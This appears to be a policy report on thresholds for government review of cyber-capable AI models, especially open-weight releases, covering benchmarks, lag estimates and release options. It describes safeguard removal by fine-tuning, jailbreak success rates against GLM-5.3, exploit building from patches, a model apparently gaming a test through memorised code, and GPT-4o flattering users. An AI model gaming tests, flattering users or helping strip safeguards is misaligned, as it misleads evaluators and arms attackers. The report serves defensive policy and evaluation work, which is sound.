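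A threshold based on a named model also has to specify the test, because two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another. In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at avoiding detection, but Astra solved more than twice as many challenges on real software. An official who looked only at the first result could truthfully call Sol "on par with Astra". A rule that used several tests would have to specify whether a model must match the reference on all of them or on any one. Requiring all would exempt a model that was very good at writing exploits but poor at moving through networks. Requiring any one is safer, provided that officials choose a few tests of skills that matter to real attackers.

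Nobody has said how close a new model's results must be to the reference model's to count as "on par", and sampling error makes this harder to judge. Suppose the reference model completes an attack in 60 of 100 attempts and a new model completes it in 50. Each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and the difference between them by about 14, so the models could be equally good. If the new model succeeded only 40 times, officials could be fairly confident that it was weaker. With ten attempts each, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 43 points, and most of the leading models would count as "on par" with one another.

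One reasonable, cautious rule would cover a new model unless the results showed that it was weaker than the reference model. A developer with a weaker model would then have a reason to test it thoroughly, since proving it was weaker would take a large number of attempts. The government should pay for those attempts or run them itself.

A developer outside the process can't do any of this, because it can't use the reference model. Google and Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview as Glasswing partners, while a small developer outside the programme could rely only on published scores. A threshold of "as capable as Mythos" would therefore be easier for some large companies to interpret than for the newcomers they compete with.

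The comparison also becomes less reliable over time. When officials likened GPT-5.6 to Mythos in late June, their own order had taken Mythos 5 offline. Developers also routinely retire old models, so the version officials name may no longer be running next year. Even if it is, testers would have to run both models on the same old software. Mozilla has since fixed flaws in Firefox, so a new model could find half as many in today's version as Mythos Preview did in the earlier one and still be better at hacking.

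### A fixed and a moving yardstick

A government that names a model also has to decide whether the threshold stays at that model's level or rises with the best model. The choice matters most for developers that trail the leaders. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed models, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, between August and November 2026. They would never reach a threshold that rose with the best closed model.

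The table gives rough scores, with Mythos Preview set at 100. A score of 200 means a model can complete hacking tasks twice as long. The scores are calculated by assuming that this length doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar fixed at Mythos Preview | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
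| Best closed model, which sets the moving bar | 100 | 180 | 281 | 587 |
| Best open-weight model, four months behind | 55 | 100 | 156 | 325 |
| Best open-weight model, seven months behind | 36 | 64 | 100 | 209 |

The scores depend on the doubling time, which could easily be wrong. Faster progress would raise the figures for 2027, but open-weight models would still cross the fixed bar between August and November, because the crossing dates depend only on the lag.

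If "state of the art" means the best model or one tied with it, the American exemption for open-weight models made no difference in this example, because the moving threshold would have excluded those models anyway. The exemption would matter only if an open-weight developer caught up with the leaders or if officials read the phrase more loosely.

A looser reading might cover any model that can handle tasks at least half as long as the best model can. A model at half the leader's level is one doubling behind, or 4.7 months. Open-weight models that trailed by four months would be at 55% of the leader's level and always covered, while those that trailed by seven months would be at 36% and never covered. The undefined margin could therefore decide whether the framework, without its exemption, would cover every leading open-weight model or none of them. The margin could also decide whether the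 framework covers a closed developer in the position that Ramkumar's sources ascribed to Meta and SpaceX. If that developer were five months behind, it would pass Mythos Preview's level in September 2026 but always fall just short of half the leader's level.

The right threshold depends on what officials are worried about. If Mythos Preview could break into a hospital's unpatched systems in April, the existence of a better model in November does not make that hospital safer. This favours a fixed threshold, at least until defenders have had time to make repairs. But a fixed threshold soon covers too many models. By April 2027, on these assumptions, even the best open-weight model would be at two to three times Mythos Preview's level, and officials would be reviewing many new models that gave attackers nothing they could not already download.

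If the concern is what a new model adds, the natural comparison is with the best model attackers can already get, as in 4E091. The best closed model is the wrong reference for this purpose because its developer may have restricted it to vetted users. For example, a closed model that scores 200 in November 2026 would be twice as capable as Mythos Preview and clearly better than any open-weight model in the table, so releasing it with weak safeguards could help attackers considerably. The most serious fault in the reported American wording, which is unrelated to open weights, is that a strict "state of the art" rule would exclude this model because another company has one that scores 281.

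If the threshold were based on downloadable models, with a four-month lag, Mythos Preview itself would drop out of the review after August 2026. That would be correct if officials cared only about marginal risk, but they would be accepting whatever danger the open-weight models had already created.

### How to name a model properly

Despite these problems, naming a model was reasonable in June 2026. GPT-5.6 was ready before the government had finished its benchmark. Officials could raise the alarm with "Mythos-like", a phrase everyone involved understood. The comparison also had evidence behind it, which a newly invented score of 70% would have lacked. Mozilla had a list of repaired flaws, and British testers had watched Mythos take over a simulated network.

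Comparison also has a technical advantage. If testers run two models under the same conditions, a mistake in the set-up is likely to affect both, so the ranking may be right even when the scores are too low. This protection is only partial, because newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget. Still, officials can say that one model is at least as good as another well before anyone knows exactly what a given score means for a bank's security.

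Officials would need to name a dated snapshot to make the comparison a usable rule, such as "Mythos Preview, the checkpoint of 7 April 2026, with safeguards off", because "Mythos" alone could refer to more than one version. Somebody must also keep that snapshot in working order. A government copy of the weights would be a tempting target for thieves, so it may be better for the developer to keep the snapshot and agree to run it for official tests.

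An evaluator with access to both the new model and the reference model should make the comparison. The AI Security Institute has tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same cyber range, and CAISI has testing agreements with both developers. The evaluator could tell a developer whether its model was above or below the reference without revealing a competitor's secrets. It could also rerun the old model when a test changed, which is the only fair way to compare models released a year apart.

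Officials should then publish the snapshot's score and the testing conditions, and use that score as the threshold in place of the name, so that a developer that has never used Mythos Preview can estimate where its own model stands. The name would then only explain why officials chose that score. Officials can still start with a name, because they can use the comparison while testers are working out the score.

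The rule should also expire on a set date unless officials renew it. Six months would be about right at the present pace. A threshold set at the level of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have come up for renewal in October. If open-weight models were four months behind, they would already have passed that level, and officials would have to decide whether reviewing closed models there still achieved anything. If the lag were seven months, officials would have had about a month left before the first open-weight model reached it.

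## What a review can do when the weights will be published

Officials can measure an open-weight model against any threshold, but the result is most useful before the developer uploads the weights. The developer can still delay the release, retrain the model or decide not to publish the weights at that stage, but nobody can take the model back once they are public.

### The upload as a deadline

People can start using a published model almost at once. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, on 10 August 2026, several common programs for running models supported it the same day, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found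 that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June because it had kept the weights. A developer that publishes its weights loses that control, as Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). It also can't see when someone is asking the model for one exploit after another.

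Officials would still have some influence over very large models. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, has 816 billion parameters. Running it at home takes two high-end Apple desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Many users will therefore rent access from hosting companies, which can filter requests and close accounts. These controls could stop a casual attacker, but a well-funded one can download a copy and run it privately. They would be even less effective for Glimmer, which runs on a single consumer graphics card.

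Giving trusted partners early copies of the weights is also risky, because one leak could end the review early. The developer can avoid this by keeping the weights and running the model as a service for them. Casper and colleagues recommend more work on staged releases, in which a developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and adjusts its plans before publishing.

Testing errors are also harder to correct after an open-weight release. If a model fails all ten attempts on a cyber range, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%. Officials might accept that uncertainty for a closed model and test again after release. For an open-weight model, they would do better to make 100 attempts before the upload, because 100 failures would lower the upper limit to 3.6%.

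### Testing the model without its safeguards

A review of a closed model can examine both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testing the safeguards is much less useful for an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to do this. Researchers are working on training methods that resist such changes, but at best these methods will make the changes take more work. That may deter amateurs, but officials still need to know how capable the model is without its safeguards.

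A developer might instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which this greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although other attempts failed. They regard it as an open question whether filtering would work for hacking, where the dangerous and useful skills overlap so much. A developer that removed everything an attacker could use would probably also remove what Mozilla needed to find flaws in Firefox.

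### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI tested for the worst case before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight releases by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would train it further.

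The OpenAI team therefore played the role of an attacker, using gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. It assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team first produced a version that almost never refused, with little loss of ability. It then trained the model to hack as well as possible, using 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, some rated high-school or college level and others unrated.

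The team tested the resulting model on professional-level puzzles and five cyber ranges. Four of the ranges were easy. In the fifth, the model had to move between several machines and exploit several flaws in an online shop. The team compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level for cybersecurity.

The extra training made very little difference. Scores on the professional puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the ranges without hints. Most of the failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and abandoning working approaches too soon, and had little to do with security. More attempts helped, but the team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts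 when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The team acknowledged that it might have underestimated the model, since it used fairly simple tools and a small training set with no previously unknown flaws in real software. The zeros on the ranges also don't show how close the model came to succeeding. The team compared gpt-oss's hacking scores only with o3's, so the study doesn't establish whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open-weight models already available.

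The study's approach is still useful, but its result is out of date. Gpt-oss gained little because it lacked the general competence to finish long tasks, and newer models have much more of it. A model like GLM-5.2, which got partway through the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company, might gain far more from the same training, but only a new test would show how much. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level, and that a series of releases could get there without any one looking like a large step.

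### What Meta has done since

Meta took a less direct approach with Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse Spark. According to the model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta did not class Glimmer as a frontier model because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta inferred that Glimmer's cyber risk was "moderate or lower" because Muse Spark 1.0, the stronger model, had that rating. The card gives Glimmer's own scores on chemistry and biology tests but none on hacking tests. Nor does it mention any attempt to find out how good at hacking Glimmer could become with further training.

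Outside specialists had at least tested the parent model, Muse Spark. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* covers multi-stage attack scenarios as well as short tasks in network security, exploit development and evasion, and reports that Muse Spark has solid basic knowledge. A distilled model is usually weaker than the one it learned from, so Meta's inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released, but it doesn't cover versions that other people might make by modifying Glimmer. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real programming work, Glimmer scored 51%, compared with 50% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 37% for the similar-sized version of Google's Gemma 4, which suggests it would be a relatively good starting point for someone who wanted to train a small model for hacking.

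Muse Spark Open is, by Meta's account, the most capable American open-weight model. Meta gave it additional safety training because the weights would be public. The company reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in its own framework. Meta published detailed results in a model card on the day of release and promised a full evaluation report later.

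Meta's announcement did not say how well the model could hack once someone had trained its safeguards away. Reviewers would want that result and the full report before the upload. An assessment of a hosted version would not be an adequate substitute. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, for example, covers how the company keeps the weights secure, but those practices offer no protection when anyone can download the weights.

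### Why the score at release isn't final

Better tools, longer running times and further training can raise a published model's score years after its release, when the developer can do nothing about the copies already in use.

Officials could allow for this by setting a lower threshold for open weights. For example, they might cover closed models that complete a cyber range in half of their attempts, and open-weight models that do so in a quarter. Nobody yet knows how large the margin should be. Officials could roughly estimate it by retesting old open-weight models with each new generation of tools and measuring how much the scores rise.

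### Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models

People also make new models from published ones. They fine-tune a model by training it further, merge models by combining their weights, or distil one model into another. The result can be better at hacking than the original, and its maker could be a large company, a student or someone anonymous.

Order 14409 lets developers ask about models they are working on, and anyone who fine-tunes a model could in principle count as a developer. The order doesn't define when a derivative counts as a new model. Requiring everyone to submit their derivatives would overwhelm officials, and the people they most wanted to hear from would ignore the requirement. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several countries, which makes it harder to decide who is accountable for any harm.

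One workable rule would make the original developer responsible for changes that others could easily make. The developer would then have to test the model with its refusals removed and after a reasonable amount of further training, as OpenAI did. Someone who made a derivative would submit it only if they had added substantial hacking ability and planned to publish it. A limit on the computing used for the extra training would be a simple first screen, and the export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in 2025 included such a limit. But merging models needs hardly any computing, so the rule should also cover anyone who deliberately builds a model for hacking, however little computing they use.

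Distillation is harder to police. Meta made Glimmer from its own model, so Meta would submit it. But an outsider could distil Muse Spark Open on private machines without Meta ever seeing the questions or the answers, and the finished model need not contain any of Meta's weights. Glimmer's model card lists producing training data for other models among its intended uses. The outsider would be the developer and should have to submit the new model, but officials might not learn that it existed until it appeared online.

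### Three ways to design the review

Suppose a lab plans to publish the weights of a model that can find 500 serious flaws in widely used software and carry out an entire attack on a poorly defended network. Officials could test the model without restricting its release, delay the release, or let the lab offer the model as a service but not publish the weights.

Testing with no power to delay is the cheapest of these. The lab would notify the government 30 days before release, and would lose no time if it did so while still finishing the model. The government would pay mostly for staff. Officials could use the month to warn hospitals and utilities, start repairs on the worst flaws and try to persuade the lab to wait. If the lab refused, attackers would get the model on schedule, while most of the 500 flaws were probably still unfixed.

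If officials could delay a release, they could give trusted partners time to use the model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Suppose the partners find and fix 400 of the 500 flaws in two months, and 70% of users have installed each fix by release day. If every flaw affects the same number of machines, the delay has closed 56% of the openings an attacker could have used (0.8 × 0.7), and that share will grow as more people update.

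This would delay the lab's release by two months in a market where rival open-weight models can appear within weeks of one another. A small lab could lose most of the attention it was counting on. The partners would need people to check and repair the flaws, which was the bottleneck in Glasswing. It would make sense to tie the delay to repair progress, with a fixed maximum so that a slow software company could not hold up the lab indefinitely.

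Patching software would not affect other skills the model may have, such as stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. If the test shows that these skills are the main danger, withholding the weights will do more good than two months of patching, because the lab could keep its filters, watch for misuse and shut the service down if necessary.

Meta already divides its models in this way by choice, publishing Muse Spark Open but keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology. A government rule would remove that choice for models above a set level.

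Much of the burden of such a rule would fall on users. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company would have to do without the model, and researchers could not examine its weights. Other users would depend on the lab to set the price and keep the model available. A lab without its own servers would have to pay someone to host the model. The protection would also be incomplete, because safeguards on a hosted model can fail, as Fable 5's did, and attackers might be able to download a similar model elsewhere. But withholding the weights has one clear advantage over publishing them, because the lab can reverse the decision later. Officials should therefore have to renew the restriction every few months, so that the lab can publish the weights once defenders have caught up.

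Testing takes so few resources that reviewers can use it on every open-weight model that passes an initial screen. A delay is justified if a model finds many flaws that partners can realistically repair. Officials should have much stronger evidence before they withhold weights, because users lose much more, and for longer, than they do from a delay.

### Testing without permission

Once the weights are published, the developer also can no longer refuse a test. Any government or researcher can download the model and examine it. Casper and colleagues note that this allowed outsiders to do independent safety research on DeepSeek's R1 when it was close to the frontier. Testers can also keep a copy indefinitely and all run exactly the same version, which would make an open-weight model a convenient reference model.

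The American exemption, which unnamed sources also described in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, doesn't prevent this kind of testing, because officials can still download such a model on the day it appears. But they give up the chance to examine it in the weeks before, when the results could still change the release.

Tests after release can still help defenders. They can show which flaws the model finds most easily, so that software companies repair those first, and they let officials check the developer's claims before its next model arrives. But testers who have the weights and not the training data will find it hard to know whether the model was trained on the answers to a test. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. Governments would also need to prepare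 their tests before release, because attackers can start work the day the weights are published.

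## How close open-weight models are to the threshold

The American threshold is classified, so outsiders can't check whether any open-weight model has crossed it. Several groups have instead estimated how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones, and most estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months. By September, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 had built exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview in at least one test.

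### How testers calculate a lag

Testers calculate a lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and counting the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached GLM-5.2's level, and it doesn't predict how long open-weight developers will need to reach 60.

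A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when closed models have just improved quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models of 2026 had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its general index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

Both indexes combine many tests into one number. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, does something similar by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the other's odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time.

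### What the estimates cover

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed study of hacking ability to date. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released. Every model got five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and twenty times as many tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

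Both models were further behind on The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has far fewer simulated attacks like this one than narrow tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

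CAISI similarly judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall ability to be close to that of GPT-5.2, from December. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind at hacking and six months behind overall. In its full report, CAISI still rated the model significantly below the strongest closed American models at hacking. CAISI (2026) had estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind overall.

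Lyptus Research measured models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they could complete, based on how long each task takes a person. According to The Decoder, the study of 291 tasks found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and that the task length the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

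In the newest estimate, dated 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index made up only of hacking tests.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
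| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Whole attacks on a network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap between open-weight and frontier models vary partly because the gap itself depends on what is tested, so a single figure leaves out real differences. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier at short hacking puzzles than at long attacks, and V4-Pro's general lag in CAISI's tests was longer than its lag on AISI's narrow tasks.

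The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, the lag is 4.2 months to the announcement of GLM-5.3 or 4.7 months to the end of the two-week delay. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so a study that counts only publicly available closed models would have to compare GLM-5.3 with a later model and would get a shorter lag.

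Differences in testing effort make the models harder to compare. AISI didn't tune its tools for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities. In the Lyptus study, raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of tasks it could handle from about 3 hours to more than 10. A study that gave every model the smaller budget could therefore understate the closed models' lead.

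However, the open-weight models cost less to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would help with tasks V4-Pro can sometimes do, such as searching a lot of code for simple flaws, but would help much less with an attack in which the model nearly always gets stuck at the same early step.

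### Kimi K3

The next serious contender was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered as a service on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, is a rare public example of a government test that came out before the planned release of the weights. The test was limited because the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted what the testers could run.

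ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. It gives partial credit as a model moves from reaching the faulty code, to crashing the program, to reading and writing its memory, and finally to running the attacker's code. Among open-weight models, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

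Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Still, its results on this range fall between those of two older models. Opus 4.6, which is five months older, averaged 16 steps without finishing, and the April version of Mythos Preview, about three months older, averaged 22 and finished three times.

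Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this, whereas the testers needed the developers' protections switched off for the closed American models.

### GLM-5.3 and the level of Mythos Preview

In September, Anthropic argued that open-weight models had reached the level of capability that led it to withhold Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and sells the kind of restricted access that the post favours, so outside evidence matters.

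The closest comparison is on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. If every attempt were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be nearly 5 percentage points either way, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 410 attempts covered 41 tasks, presumably with ten tries at each, and tries at the same task aren't independent.

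The same comparison shows how much the leading models had improved. In July, the best closed models had achieved full code execution on about half of these tasks in the British and American tests. Differences in budget or set-up may explain some of the gap, but GLM-5.3 tied with a model from April, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September.

Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. It found other exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's time. Experts ran these demonstrations and knew where to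 look and when to step in, so the results don't show how often a less skilled user would succeed.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step for open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues cite a 17 September CAISI assessment that ranked it the most cyber-capable model of its kind. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

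Estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. This is compatible with GLM-5.3's ExploitBench result if the model is unusually good at the kind of exploit tested there and weaker elsewhere. Tests of whole attacks provide some evidence for that. The testing company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the company had first seen this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

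Irregular also found that memorized code may inflate some scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the program from memory. A model that can recall the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original. In some runs, the model used the recalled code only to confirm a flaw it had already found, so a smaller share of the successes depended on recall. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it.

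On the evidence up to November, a review with a threshold fixed at the exploit-building ability Mythos Preview showed in April would probably cover GLM-5.3. If the threshold also required the ability to carry out whole attacks, it is much less clear that the review would cover GLM-5.3. No open-weight model comes near a threshold set by the best closed model of the autumn.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

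Some people thought open-weight models had reached that level much sooner. In April, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the security company AISLE claimed that small open-weight models could reproduce much of the analysis behind the discoveries credited to Mythos Preview. AISLE had isolated the code containing flaws described in the announcement and asked the models to examine it.

Testing a model only on code known to be faulty leaves out most of the search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) and one has a serious flaw. A small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time, but it also flags 5% of sound functions. If testers show it only the faulty function, it looks excellent. If they run it on the whole program, it produces about 500 false alarms and, most of the time, one real finding. A maintainer who spent an hour on each report would need three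 months of full-time work to check them all.

A fairer test would mix the faulty function with many sound ones, or also show the model the repaired version and check whether it still reports a flaw. A stronger test would require a working demonstration of the flaw. Such demonstrations made AI bug reports useful to Mozilla.

AISLE's result still has some value because a company could use a cheap model to scan every function and a better one to check what it flags. Mozilla's experience suggests that the system around the model matters a great deal. The result also fits Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview's lead was clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. Epoch AI adds that the early benchmarks were nearly saturated and may have hidden that lead until harder tests such as ExploitBench appeared. But Anthropic withheld the model because of its ability to build exploits, and recognising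 a flaw in a selected piece of code falls far short of building an exploit.

### What a new release adds

Even a model that matches Mythos Preview might carry less marginal risk in October than it would have in April, because other models have appeared and defenders have had time to work.

The idea of marginal risk shaped American policy in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency in the Commerce Department, used it in a report on open-weight models. The agency compared the models' risks with those of closed models and existing technology, found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government keep monitoring them. Earlier that year, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had published a more detailed method, in which analysts name a specific threat, establish what risks and defences exist without open models, show what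 risk open models add, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. The researchers applied it to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low. Both works came out about two years before Mythos Preview, so their conclusions are more out of date than their method.

Before GLM-5.3, a criminal who couldn't write exploits but wanted to attack people through their browsers could buy an exploit, try to get around a closed model's safeguards, or download Kimi K3. Kimi K3 had produced no complete exploit in its 41 ExploitBench results, while GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts a few weeks later. Different groups ran the two tests, but the change is large enough to suggest a real increase in the exploit-writing ability that anyone could download. The next open-weight model with the same ability would add much less, because GLM-5.3 is already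 available.

The defences had changed too. In April Mozilla fixed about as many Firefox security bugs as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI described a wider spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview and took it as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale, though some of those flaws may not have been fixed.

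Attackers can also find flaws by studying the patches that fix them. A Firefox patch may appear in the public code before the updated browser reaches users. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but the code change alone can be enough to reveal the flaw. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code.

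An open-weight model can now do this as well. An Epoch AI report published on 29 October found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet shipped into working exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Six months of repairs don't protect against that kind of attack, because each new fix can reveal a new target, so faster updates would help more.

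How much defenders have repaired after six months depends on the software. Someone whose browser updates itself is probably safe from most of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April. A hospital with old equipment or a home with an unsupported router is less likely to be. Months after the Glasswing repairs began, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in one browser and combined them during a session run by Anthropic, which suggests that new flaws remain even in browsers.

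Officials could have a new open-weight model search the current versions of important programs for serious flaws, then count how many of the flaws it finds remain unfixed. If the model found 200 and all but 10 already had widely installed fixes, releasing it would add little risk through those flaws. If 150 were still unfixed, defenders would need more time. This count would be better evidence of marginal risk than a lag in months, which doesn't show whether anyone used that time to patch.

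### Recorded attacks and recorded defence

Evidence of how people use these models is much weaker than evidence of what the models can do. A consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that members of Russian-language hacking forums discussed in June how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The chief technology officer of another security company, Armadin, said the model could help attackers adapt once they were inside a network. The forum discussions are evidence of interest and the Armadin comment is an expert's opinion about what is possible, but neither documents an attack.

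State hackers have used an open-weight model in at least one documented case. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The malware sent requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder through a service hosted by Hugging Face, then ran the commands the model returned to collect files and information about the infected computer. The commands were fairly ordinary, and a competent programmer could have included them in the malware from the start. The case shows that a state's hackers were willing to use an open-weight model, but not that they gained much from it.

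Researchers at New York University built the PromptLock ransomware, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its code, as an experiment. They explained this after the security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found the ransomware.

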